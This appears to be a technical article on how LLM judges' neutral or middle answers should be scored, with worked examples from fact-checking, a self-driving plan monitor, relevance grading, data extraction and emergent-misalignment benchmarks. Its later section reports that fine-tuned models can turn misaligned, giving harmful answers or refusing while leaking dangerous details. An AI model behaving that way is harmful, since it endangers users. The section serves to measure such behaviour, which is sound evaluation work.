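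The models could also tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones to some extent. On 600 further questions whose correct answer was "Unknown", they chose it 85.1% of the time. How often an "Unknown" answer is right also depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. If 100 of 1,000 were, models with these rates would answer "Unknown" to about 85 of them and to about 310 of the other 900, so only about one "Unknown" in five would be right.

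The models were answering questions, not judging texts, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for LLM judges. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. But answering the logic questions is like checking a summary in that the model looks for support in a given text and can easily mistake a failed search for a lack of support. That would explain why "Unknown" became more common as the proofs grew longer. It would also explain why, when Ling and colleagues asked the models about their neutral answers, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to an unanswerable question rather than their own inability to answer. A judge that fails to find the relevant passage in a long article could likewise report that the article doesn't address the summary's claim.

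A neutral answer can also reflect reluctance to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models respond freely to 105 political prompts, then used a second model to sort the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They left out a middle category because taking a middle position is not the same as declining to answer, and they analysed the refusals separately. The unmodified models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama, often avoided the subject instead of leaning left or right. Counting those refusals as middle positions would have made the models look moderate, so the method is still useful even though current models may behave differently.

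### When judges avoid the option

Judges can also fail to choose a neutral answer when it fits. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. Judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. AVeriTeC labels this claim as conflicting, but a panel of three judges, voting by majority, answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

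Xu ran the panel and four newer single judges on 150 claims labelled as conflicting and 35 labelled as having too little evidence. The prompt strongly favoured the "conflicting" option, with four conditions for using it, an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu later repeated the test on the single judges with a plain prompt that only named the four options and explained each in a few words.

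| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Took a side on conflicting claims, plain prompt | Took a side with too little evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | not tested | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |

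With the plain prompt, which is closer to what many evaluators write, all four judges took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. The detailed prompt greatly reduced this error, but it added between 2 and 15 false "conflicting" answers on 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way. Xu writes at one point that it reduced these false answers, but the paper's table shows the opposite. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side 51 fewer times and gave 9 more false "conflicting" answers, a trade-off most evaluators would accept.

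Judges seem able to tell conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. When the panel gave a neutral answer to a claim with conflicting evidence, it chose "conflicting" 116 times and "not enough evidence" 6 times. On claims with too little evidence, it chose "not enough evidence" 24 times and "conflicting" 5 times. A single catch-all option would have lost this distinction. Judges also tend not to use a neutral option whose meaning doesn't fit the claim. In an earlier setup that offered only "supports", "refutes" and "not enough evidence", the panel took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims.

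To test whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu gave each single judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh query, asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check on the method because they often reported no conflict where they had reported one earlier, so it remains unclear whether they had missed the conflict.

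Xu thinks the judges recognised the conflict and overrode it. But the two judges identified the conflict in a separate query, which shows that they could see it when asked, but not that they considered it when they gave the verdict. A judge might also quote evidence on both sides and still reasonably think that one side is much stronger. For example, many readers would call the claim about masks and hypoxia refuted, despite the qualification about lung patients.

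The reference labels are a further weakness. Xu had two people independently pick out the conflicting claims from a set of 20. One picked three and the other picked two, with none in common. A separate reading of the same 20 claims found nine with no clear condition for being true. Four of these gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for them. No amount of evidence can settle claims this unclear. Some of the verdicts that Xu counts as taking a side may therefore be defensible, because the claim is vague or its label is debatable.

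A second test avoids part of this problem by building each conflict from a supporting and a refuting passage, taken from different versions of a Wikipedia page. The four judges took a side on 24% to 38% of these claims, so the behaviour is not limited to AVeriTeC's labels. But gpt-oss-120b, the worst judge on AVeriTeC, was the best here. In some pairs, one passage may also update the other, and a judge could reasonably trust the newer one.

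Several common remedies missed most of the cases where a judge wrongly took a side. The panel's confidence averaged 0.90 when it did so and 0.93 when it was right to take a side, so no useful threshold separates the two. Of the 27 wrong cases with three valid votes, only 13 had a judge that was outvoted after giving a neutral answer. Answer probabilities did not help either in a run with gpt-oss-120b, which wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. In all 57 cases where it wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely words, so storing the probability of each letter would not reveal the conflict.

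Three of the four single judges did better when they had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. With this step, gpt-oss-120b wrongly took a side on 14 fewer claims, with no overall increase in false conflicts. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side on 17 fewer claims but added 11 false conflicts, so much of its gain came from answering "conflicting" more often. Terra still wrongly took a side on 27 claims, and for 18 of those its own list included evidence against its verdict.

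Radharapu and colleagues found that models took sides on divisive questions more often when they judged a pair of opposing answers than when they answered the question themselves. However, the judges were rating helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so they may have picked a winner only because one answer was better written. A tie is also ambiguous, since it can mean that both answers are good or that both are useless. When the researchers replaced the full answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", the judge scored both very low and became extremely neutral.

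The same judge can both over-use and under-use the neutral answer. The models that Ling and colleagues tested took a side on about 15% of unanswerable questions, which is within the range for Xu's judges on claims with too little evidence. But they also answered "Unknown" to a third of the answerable questions. A judge could give the right number of neutral answers and still give most of them to the wrong items.

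### Finding out what the neutral answers mean

The news company can start by splitting the option by reason. It could print the reasons as separate options, or keep one neutral option and ask a follow-up question only when the judge picks it. The survey results favour the follow-up, and it leaves the main prompt short. Since models nearly always blame the item, the follow-up should ask for something that a person or a program can check:

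> You did not choose A or B. Which of these applies?
>
> 1: The article is cut off or missing. Copy its last sentence.
>
> 2: The article contradicts itself. Copy both passages.
>
> 3: The summary makes no factual claim.
>
> 4: The definition of "unsupported" does not settle the case. Copy the phrase in question.
>
> 5: None of these.

A short program can confirm that the copied passages are in the article or the summary. Summaries under 5 are then the best candidates for a middling degree or for reluctance. A judge may still invent a reason after the fact, so the answers help sort the summaries but don't establish why the judge chose neutral.

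Rerunning the neutral items with two options shows whether the judge had a leaning. Ling and colleagues could compare the judge's accuracy with 50% because half their questions were true and half false, but the company can't because most of its summaries are sound. In the running example, a two-option judge with its cut-off at 1.0 would flag 15 of the 24 faulty summaries in the neutral group and 83 of the 218 sound ones. It would be right on 62% of the group, while answering "no" to everything would be right on 90%. The company can instead compare recall with the false positive rate within the group, here 62% and 38%. The gap means the judge can still tell faulty summaries from sound ones to some degree. If most of the articles were missing, the two figures would be nearly equal.

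The company should also repeat the three-option prompt on the same items, because some answers change from run to run. When Ling and colleagues asked the same questions three more times, 66% of the neutral answers stayed neutral every time. Items whose answers change are probably close to a cut-off. The company should leave summaries out of the two-option rerun if the question does not apply to them, since either answer would be meaningless.

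Reading a sample is slower but reveals what the judge can't report. Someone could pick 50 of the 242 neutral summaries at random and assign each to one of the six meanings. If 30 of them had a cut-off article, the share in the whole group would be between about 48% and 72%, allowing for sampling error. That is precise enough for the company to check its article database before changing the prompt.

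That sample doesn't show under-use of the neutral answer, because the judge answered "yes" or "no" on those items. Unless such items are common, reading a few dozen "yes" and "no" answers will turn up very few. Making test cases is quicker. One way is to cut 20 articles in half just before a passage that the summary relies on, add a contradictory date to another 20, and count how often the judge still answers A or B. These cases are more clear-cut than natural ones, so a good result on them is only a minimum requirement. Natural cases need labels from two people working separately, who would have to agree more closely than Xu's two reviewers did.

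## Scoring a neutral answer as positive or negative

Suppose the news company has replaced the truncated articles and filtered out the summaries that make no claim. The three-option judge still answers "neutral" for 242 of the 1,000 summaries, and the answer now means a middling amount of evidence. The company has to report one figure for the share of summaries with an unsupported claim, which is 12.9% if neutral answers count as negative and 37.1% if they count as positive.

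The choice depends mostly on q, the share of neutral answers that are truly positive. In the running example, 24 of the 242 neutral summaries contain an unsupported claim, so q is 10%. This is no higher than the base rate, although the word "neutral" suggests an even chance. Counting the whole group as positive would catch those 24 summaries but add 218 false alarms. The company can estimate q by having people label a sample of the neutral answers.

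### A rule for each aim

The simplest aim is to keep the total cost of errors low. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the neutral group counts as negative, each truly positive item in it costs C_FN. If it counts as positive, each truly negative item costs C_FP. Counting it as positive is cheaper when q × C_FN is greater than (1 − q) × C_FP, which gives the rule

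count neutral as positive if q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the example, catching the 24 faulty summaries justifies 218 false alarms only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. An editor can ask whether finding one unsupported claim is worth reading ten neutral summaries.

For F1, it helps to write the measure as a single fraction:

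F1 = 2 × true positives / (flags + all positives).

With only "yes" counted, that is 138/229, or 0.60. Adding the neutral group puts another 48 on top (twice the 24 true positives) and another 242 below, giving 186/471, or 0.39. The added part is itself a fraction, 48/242, which equals 2q. Adding two fractions top and bottom always gives a value between them, so F1 rises only if 2q is higher than the F1 without the neutral group:

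count neutral as positive if q > F1 / 2.

Half of 0.60 is 0.30, well above 10%, so counting neutral as negative gives the higher F1. The test gives the same answer with an F1 calculated with neutral counted as positive, so it can be used when that is the only published figure.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the corresponding result for classifiers that give each item a probability. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short proof. With several middle options, an evaluator can start by counting the option with the highest share of positives as positive, then keep adding the option with the next highest share as long as that share is at least half the F1 so far. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows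 why the order should follow the chance of being positive. An option such as "cannot tell" should also be ordered by its share of positives, regardless of where it appears in the printed list.

For F-beta, the same argument gives a threshold of F-beta / (1 + β²), where F-beta is again the score without the neutral group. A larger β lowers the threshold. In the example, counting neutral answers as positive improves the score only when β is above about 2.4. It would lower F2 from 0.65 to 0.60 but raise F3 from 0.67 to 0.73.

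Counting neutral as positive raises recall by the share of positives that received a neutral answer, and raises the false positive rate by the share of negatives that did. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, improves if neutral answers are more common among the positives, that is, if q is above the base rate. Both shares are 24% in the example, so J is the same whether neutral counts as positive or negative.

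Sometimes the aim is to meet a minimum precision. Counting the neutral group as positive makes precision an average of the "yes" answers' precision and q, weighted by the size of each group. Here it falls from 53% to 25%. A team that requires 50% must leave the neutral group out, but one that requires only 20% could include it, even though q is 10%, because the "yes" answers raise the average.

If the company instead needs a recall of at least 80%, it has to count neutral as positive however low q is, unless it can find a better way to pick out the faulty summaries in the neutral group. Counting only "yes" as positive catches 69% of the faulty summaries, and counting neutral as well catches 93%. If the company needs 95%, neither scoring rule is enough, and it has to change the judge or the prompt.

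| Aim | Count neutral as positive if | Threshold in the example | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost, errors equally bad | q > 1/2 | 50% | Negative |
| Least cost, a miss 20 times as bad | q > 1/21 | 5% | Positive |
| Highest F1 | q > F1/2 | 30% | Negative |
| Highest F2 | q > F2/5 | 13% | Negative |
| Highest F3 | q > F3/10 | 7% | Positive |
| Highest J | q > base rate | 10% | No difference |
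| Precision of at least 50% | Precision stays at 50% or more | None on q alone | Negative |
| Recall of at least 80% | "Yes" alone falls short | None on q | Positive |

### Estimates and limits

The company wanted a rate, so J is the natural measure, because it determines how much an imperfect judge shrinks real differences. The two scoring rules tie on J, but they are not equally good. Suppose the company knows the judge's error rates and uses them to correct the measured rate on a new batch of 1,000 summaries. The standard error of the corrected rate would be about 1.7 percentage points with neutral as negative and 2.5 with neutral as positive. Counting neutral as positive flags more summaries, so the count varies more by chance, and the correction magnifies that variation equally under both rules.

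If the company instead wants to claim that the rate is at least or at most some figure, the direction of the claim matters more than q. Neutral answers should count as negative for a lower bound and as positive for an upper bound, but that alone does not make the bound valid. In the example, even the strict rule gives 12.9%, above the true rate of 10%, because the 60 false alarms among the "yes" answers outnumber the 31 misses. A valid lower bound would need a stricter standard for "yes" or a correction for the false alarms.

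### Why the aims disagree

Each rule implies a limit on how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more positive. In the example, scoring the neutral group as positive adds about nine false alarms for each extra positive caught. The limit under F1 is 2.3 at this point. Under J it is nine, because there are nine negatives for every positive and J gives the two classes equal total weight. With a rule that assigns a weight to each type of error, the evaluator sets the limit directly.

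An evaluator who picks J or F1 because it is standard also chooses, probably without noticing, how many false alarms to accept for each extra catch. At a base rate of 1%, maximising J means accepting up to 99. That may be reasonable in a search for dangerous behaviour, but hardly in a search for loose paraphrases.

The trade-off F1 implies between false alarms and missed faults also depends on how well the judge is doing. The lower the judge's F1, the lower the threshold for flagging, so a poor judge can improve its score by flagging more. At a base rate of 10%, any judge whose "yes" answers give an F1 below 0.20 would raise it by flagging a neutral group, even if faults were no more common in that group than in the whole batch. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier with no information, which gets its best F1 by calling everything positive. Doing so on the 1,000 summaries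 would give an F1 of 0.18. Lipton and colleagues consider this undesirable when positives are rare, and it is a good reason not to use F1 to choose the scoring rule for a weak judge.

The base rate also changes q. Suppose the judge answers "neutral" for a share n₊ of the positives and n₋ of the negatives. Then

q / (1 − q) = (n₊ / n₋) × b / (1 − b),

where b is the base rate. The ratio n₊ / n₋ describes the judge and should hold across batches of similar difficulty, but q does not. In the example the ratio is 1, so q always equals the base rate:

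| Base rate | q | Half of F1 without neutral | F1 without neutral | F1 with neutral | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 99 |

At a base rate above about 38%, counting neutral as positive gives a higher F1. A test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound summaries has a base rate of 50%, so a company that tested its judge on one would choose to count neutral as positive. On ordinary summaries, it would then get an F1 of 0.39 instead of 0.60. To avoid this, the company can take n₊ and n₋ from the test set and calculate q for the base rate it expects in use.

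### A cut-off sweep on a driving monitor

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested judges on a model for self-driving cars. The model outputs a written plan, such as changing to the left lane, and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. A judge scores how well each pair of plan and path matches, from 1 for a contradiction to 5 for clear consistency. The positive verdict is "inconsistent", and low scores count as positive, so raising the cut-off flags more pairs. People had labelled 26 of the 100 test pairs as inconsistent.

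Yu and colleagues used four judges and two kinds of prompt. The "ego-frame" prompt described the path only relative to the car's starting position and direction, while the "lane-aware" prompt added its position relative to the lane. Each cell shows precision, recall and F1 when every score up to the cut-off counts as positive.

| Input | Cut-off | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | Jev 1.14 |
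|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-frame | 1 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.50 / 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.35 / 0.38 |
| Ego-frame | 2 | 0.44 / 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.81 / 0.56 |
| Ego-frame | 3 | 0.43 / 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.85 / 0.54 |
| Ego-frame | 4 | 0.33 / 0.92 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.88 / 0.46 |
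| Lane-aware | 1 | 0.85 / 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.27 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.38 / 0.51 |
| Lane-aware | 2 | 0.59 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.51 / 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Lane-aware | 3 | 0.55 / 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.96 / 0.63 |
| Lane-aware | 4 | 0.45 / 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.92 / 0.59 | 0.34 / 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.96 / 0.46 |

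For Opus with the lane-aware prompt, letting a score of 3 raise a flag lowered precision from 0.84 to 0.60 and raised recall from 0.81 to 0.96. The published figures are detailed enough to work out what each of its scores was worth:

| Score from Opus | Pairs | Inconsistent according to people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 3% |
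| 5 | 23 | 0 | 0% |

The q for the middle score is 0.24. This is below 0.41, half the F1 at cut-off 2, so treating a 3 as consistent gives a higher F1. It also gives a slightly higher J, since Opus gave a 3 to 15% of the inconsistent pairs and 18% of the consistent ones. Flagging the 3s is worthwhile if missing an inconsistency is more than 3.25 times as bad as a false alarm. The scoring instructions place a 3 at the bottom of the consistent range, so it does not mean "undecided" here, even though it is in the middle of the scale. That fits the sharp drop between 2 and 3.

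With only 17 pairs in the group, sampling error alone leaves q anywhere between about 10% and 47%, so even the conclusion about F1 is uncertain. The benchmark also sampled scenes for variety, so its share of inconsistent paths may differ from that in ordinary driving. If only 5% of paths were inconsistent in ordinary driving, q would fall to about 4%, and flagging the 3s would be worthwhile only if a miss was about 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

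The other judges used the middle score differently. With the lane-aware prompt, Qwen gave a 3 to only three pairs, all consistent. DeepSeek gave it to six, of which two were inconsistent, so q is 33%. Counting DeepSeek's 3s as negative gives the higher F1, because q is below half of its F1 (half is 39%), but counting them as positive gives the higher J, because q is above the base rate of 26%. Six pairs are far too few to decide how DeepSeek's 3s should be scored, but they show that a scoring rule chosen for one judge may not suit another that uses the same scale.

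Yu and colleagues match the cut-off to what happens after an alarm. They suggest a cut-off of 1 for a disruptive response, such as switching to a fallback manoeuvre, and 4 for a minor one, such as logging the path for review. This is a better basis for the choice than F1, which would lead to the same cut-off for both responses, because it was highest or tied for highest at cut-off 2 for every judge with either input. The table also shows that better evidence can raise both precision and recall, whereas moving the cut-off raised one and lowered the other. At cut-off 2, giving Opus the lane position raised precision from 0.55 to 0.84 and recall from 0.69 to 0.81.

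### Three splits of a relevance scale

A scoring rule can also change what the reference labels mean. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which language models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, using a scale of 0 (irrelevant), 1 (related), 2 (highly relevant) and 3 (perfectly relevant). Eight teams, including the organisers, submitted 42 sets of ratings for 4,423 query-passage pairs that people had already rated.

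There are three ways to split the four grades into relevant and irrelevant. Rahmani and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for each split, which doesn't give precision or recall on its own. Both can be calculated by combining kappa with the counts of how often people and each judge used each grade, which the paper also reports. The last two columns show the results for the submission with the highest kappa on the full scale, which used GPT-4o.

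| Grades that count as relevant | Relevant according to people | Average kappa of 42 submissions | Highest kappa | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 77% | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 27% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 64% | 46% |
| 3 only | 9% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 45% | 30% |

The definition of "relevant" gets stricter from the top row to the bottom, yet precision and recall both fall. On the driving monitor, a stricter cut-off usually raised precision because the human labels stayed fixed. Here the split also applies to the human grades, so each row is a different classification task, and the tasks get harder. Kappa also tends to be lower when one class is rare, which may explain part of the drop in the last row.

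Agreement is little help in choosing between the first two splits. Kappa was higher for 22 submissions when "related" counted as relevant, and higher for the other 20 when it counted as irrelevant. The difference was large for some judges. One that used GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt gave grade 0 to only 777 pairs, while people gave it to 2,005. Its kappa was 0.13 when "related" counted as relevant and 0.29 when it didn't, because people had graded many of its "related" passages as irrelevant. Another submission, which combined the answers to nine prompts, had a kappa of 0.40 when "related" counted as relevant and 0.26 when it didn't.

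The definitions of the grades are a better guide to where to split them. A "related" passage seems to be on the subject but does not answer the query, so someone building a search engine that must return answers should count it as irrelevant, even if the judge agrees with people slightly more often under the other split. To find out how to score the judge's middle grade, they would then keep the human definition fixed and move only the judge's cut-off. The published kappas can't show the result, because both change together in them.

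### Partial answers that count as correct

Published evaluations rarely report q. Most follow a convention, and each convention favours one kind of error:

| Field | Middle answer | How it counts | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | "Partially correct" | As correct | Accepting incomplete values |
| Fact-checking, one convention | "Cannot tell from evidence" | As unsupported | Flagging true claims |
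| Fact-checking, another convention | "Insufficient" | Not as refuted | Missing false claims |
| Emergent misalignment | An alignment score from 30 to about 50 | As not misaligned | Missing partly harmful answers |

In *From archive to resource*, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) describe how the drug companies Bayer and Roche used language models to extract details such as species, diet and dosing from old animal studies. An LLM judge compared each extracted value with one that experts had recorded. It could answer "Correct", "Partially Correct" or "Incorrect", with further options for missing values. The scoring rule counted partial matches as true positives, such as "Oral" where the expert had written "Oral Gavage" (dosing through a tube into the stomach).

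In this scheme, a wrong value counts as a false positive, and only a value the system missed counts as a false negative. How partial matches are counted therefore affects precision much more than recall. Suppose that experts recorded 100 values, and the system got 80 right, 15 partly right and 3 wrong, and missed 2. Precision would be 97% if partial matches counted as correct and 82% if they counted as errors, while recall would be 98% either way. Bayer's average precision on its main set of 205 studies was 96.2% across 44 fields, but without the number of partial matches, it is hard to say how much that figure depends on how they were counted.

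Whether the convention is reasonable depends on the use. The companies want to reuse control animals from old studies in place of new ones, which requires the conditions to match. "Oral" distinguishes animals dosed by mouth from injected ones, but not animals dosed by tube from those that ate the drug in their food. Here q is the share of partial matches that are good enough for the intended use, and it could be high for one field and close to zero for another.

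### When missing evidence counts as unsupported

The news summaries are checked only against the article. A claim that the complete article never mentions is unsupported by definition, so a judge that has read the article and found nothing about it should answer "yes", and "not enough evidence" should count as positive. In general fact-checking, however, the evidence is whatever a search happened to find, and the search may find nothing to support a true claim.

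*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) counts its human annotators' "Cannot tell from evidence" answers as unsupported when comparing them with automatic labels, just as the automatic fact-checkers do. Where both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one checker, VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels, which is its precision if "unsupported" is the positive verdict. The other 35% were claims that both annotators found support for, even though "Cannot tell" answers counted as agreeing with an "unsupported" label. A reader who took "unsupported" to mean "false" would overstate the number of errors even more.

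*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote, uses the opposite convention. Its judge may answer "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the judge must answer "insufficient". The paper explains that a judge without this rule mistakes missing evidence for contradiction, which inflates the rate of false claims. That reason is sound, but the refuted share then understates how much a model makes up, because sources will seldom contradict an invented minor detail about an obscure person. Either convention is defensible if the rate is called "unsupported" under the first and "contradicted" under the second.

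The mix of claims that get a neutral answer also varies between judges. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three models on scientific claims, of which 50.4% truly lacked enough evidence. Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 63.9% of the claims and Llama 3.1 for 60.0%, so at least 21% of Qwen3's neutral answers and 16% of Llama's were wrong. Mistral gave that answer for 48.2%, which is closer to the true share, but it answered "Support" for 179 claims that lacked evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3. Merging neutral and negative answers into one "unsupported" verdict would turn some of Qwen3's wrong neutral answers into false alarms, and would not catch the claims that Mistral wrongly marked "Support".

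The kind of text matters too. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that language models' main error on informal and scientific material was answering "not enough information" too often, since searches there often return passages that are related to the claim but don't settle it. An evaluator who measures q on political claims should therefore measure it again before scoring medical ones.

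Conventions also determine the final label when several labels disagree. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a human label of "Supported" or "Refuted" takes precedence over "NotEnoughInfo", because the annotator who gave it had found evidence. This makes sense if the other annotators missed the passage, but it also lets one annotator's misreading override their labels. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. These two people were shown the original passage, so the check is weak evidence of how often annotators miss one.

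*An Experimental Study* tried the reverse, with much worse results. It paired each language model with a smaller model trained to recognise support and contradiction, and changed the answer to "Not Enough Evidence" when the two disagreed. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong answers and overrode 133 right ones. For Mistral, which made more errors, it corrected 77 and overrode 178. The change mostly discarded correct answers because the language model was right in at least 76% of the disagreements.

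### Cut-offs on alignment scores

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers usually measure this by having a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, thresholds it calls established.

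*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) keeps these cut-offs in a benchmark of eight kinds of bad behaviour. Its scoring instructions define 50 as a partial case, which for dangerous content includes an answer that declines the main request but still gives away useful details. Such an answer counts as not misaligned. This suits a researcher who wants to show that the effect exists, since the answers that do count as misaligned are fairly clear. It is a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because leaked details are part of the danger.

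Human checks in a related study support the same conclusion. The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which also gave alignment and coherence scores, caught 85.1% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest. In a further audit of 80 answers, a rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's positives and found 20 more that it had missed. All the judge's errors in this audit were misses, though their share is higher than usual because the sample deliberately included answers close to the cut-off.

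Even how the rule treats a single score value can matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers from several fine-tuned models under two readings of the rule, which differ in whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned.

| Training data | Judge | 30 doesn't count | 30 counts | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
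| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% | Not available |
| Harmless answers about excrement | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% | 4.52% |
| Harmless answers about excrement | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% | Not available |

For the legal data, about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30, the boundary, because the judge tends to give round scores. The last column uses the probability-weighted average instead of the written score. Gupta and colleagues recommend this average because it almost never equals exactly 30, so the rate is the same whether or not a 30 counts as misaligned. The rate could still be wrong, and only human labels could show how many of the answers that scored 30 were truly misaligned.

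The judge prompt that Gupta and colleagues print for two of these experiments includes an instruction to return a number when unsure, so as not to miss harmful cases. The cut-off then discards the doubtful cases that the instruction was meant to keep. A team that wants to avoid misses has to design both the prompt and the scoring rule to keep those cases.

Changing the cut-off can affect comparisons between models or training methods less than it affects the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) rescored 75 matched training runs at five cut-offs from 20 to 40, without running the judge again. The share of runs in which the training reduced misalignment fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how many of the doubtful answers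 are counted as misaligned. The training also seems to have had less effect on the worst answers.

The coherence score needs its own cut-off. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score, so without this cut-off a model could look more harmful only because it had become less fluent. The paper accepts answers with a coherence of exactly 50, which most of the other studies reject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally excludes answers with a coherence of 50 or less, but raises the cut-off to 99 in one set of experiments.

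A refusal can need different scores on different questions. When a request is dangerous, Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behaviour, so it stays in the total as a negative. When the test is whether the model states a fact correctly, they leave refusals out, because the judge has nothing to compare with the reference. Scoring a refusal by what it means for each question is sounder than applying one rule to the whole benchmark.

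These choices also affect later decisions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) calls a saved version of a model dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers are misaligned. It compared several limits by F0.5, which favours precision. A limit of 5% scored best, but the paper chose 6% because it scored within 0.2 points of that and led to far fewer misses. That is a sensible way to choose between near-equal options, though the 6% limit is meaningful only together with the cut-off for single answers. With the same answers and the same judge, the model trained on aesthetic tastes would be safe at 3.72% or dangerous at 9.62%, depending only on whether a score of 30 counts as misaligned.

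## Keeping neutral as an outcome of its own

Each scoring rule puts all 242 doubtful summaries on one side. The news company could instead report them as a third category, give them half credit, drop them, or defer them to a person or a second judge. The table compares these choices with the two scoring rules, for a true rate of 10%.

| Treatment of the neutral answers | Reported rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
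|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as negative | 12.9% | 53% | 69% | 7% |
| Counted as positive | 37.1% | 25% | 93% | 31% |
| Reported as a third category | 12.9% "yes", 24.2% neutral | 53% | 69%, with 24% undecided | 7%, with 24% undecided |
| Counted as half positive | 25.0% | 32% | 81% | 19% |
| Dropped | 17.0% | 53% | 91% of those left | 9% of those left |
| Deferred to a reviewer who is always right | 15.3% | 61% | 93% | 7% |

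Every reported rate is too high, because 60 of the 129 "yes" answers are false alarms and no way of scoring the neutral answers removes them. Correcting for the false alarms requires labelled examples. Reporting neutral as a third category at least shows readers how much the rate depends on the doubtful cases.

Half credit has the same effect, on average, as tossing a coin for each neutral summary. The two-option judge from the earlier example did better, with a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%, because it still used the weak evidence in borderline cases. So if the company needs a verdict on every summary, asking the judge again with two options is likely to work better than half credit.

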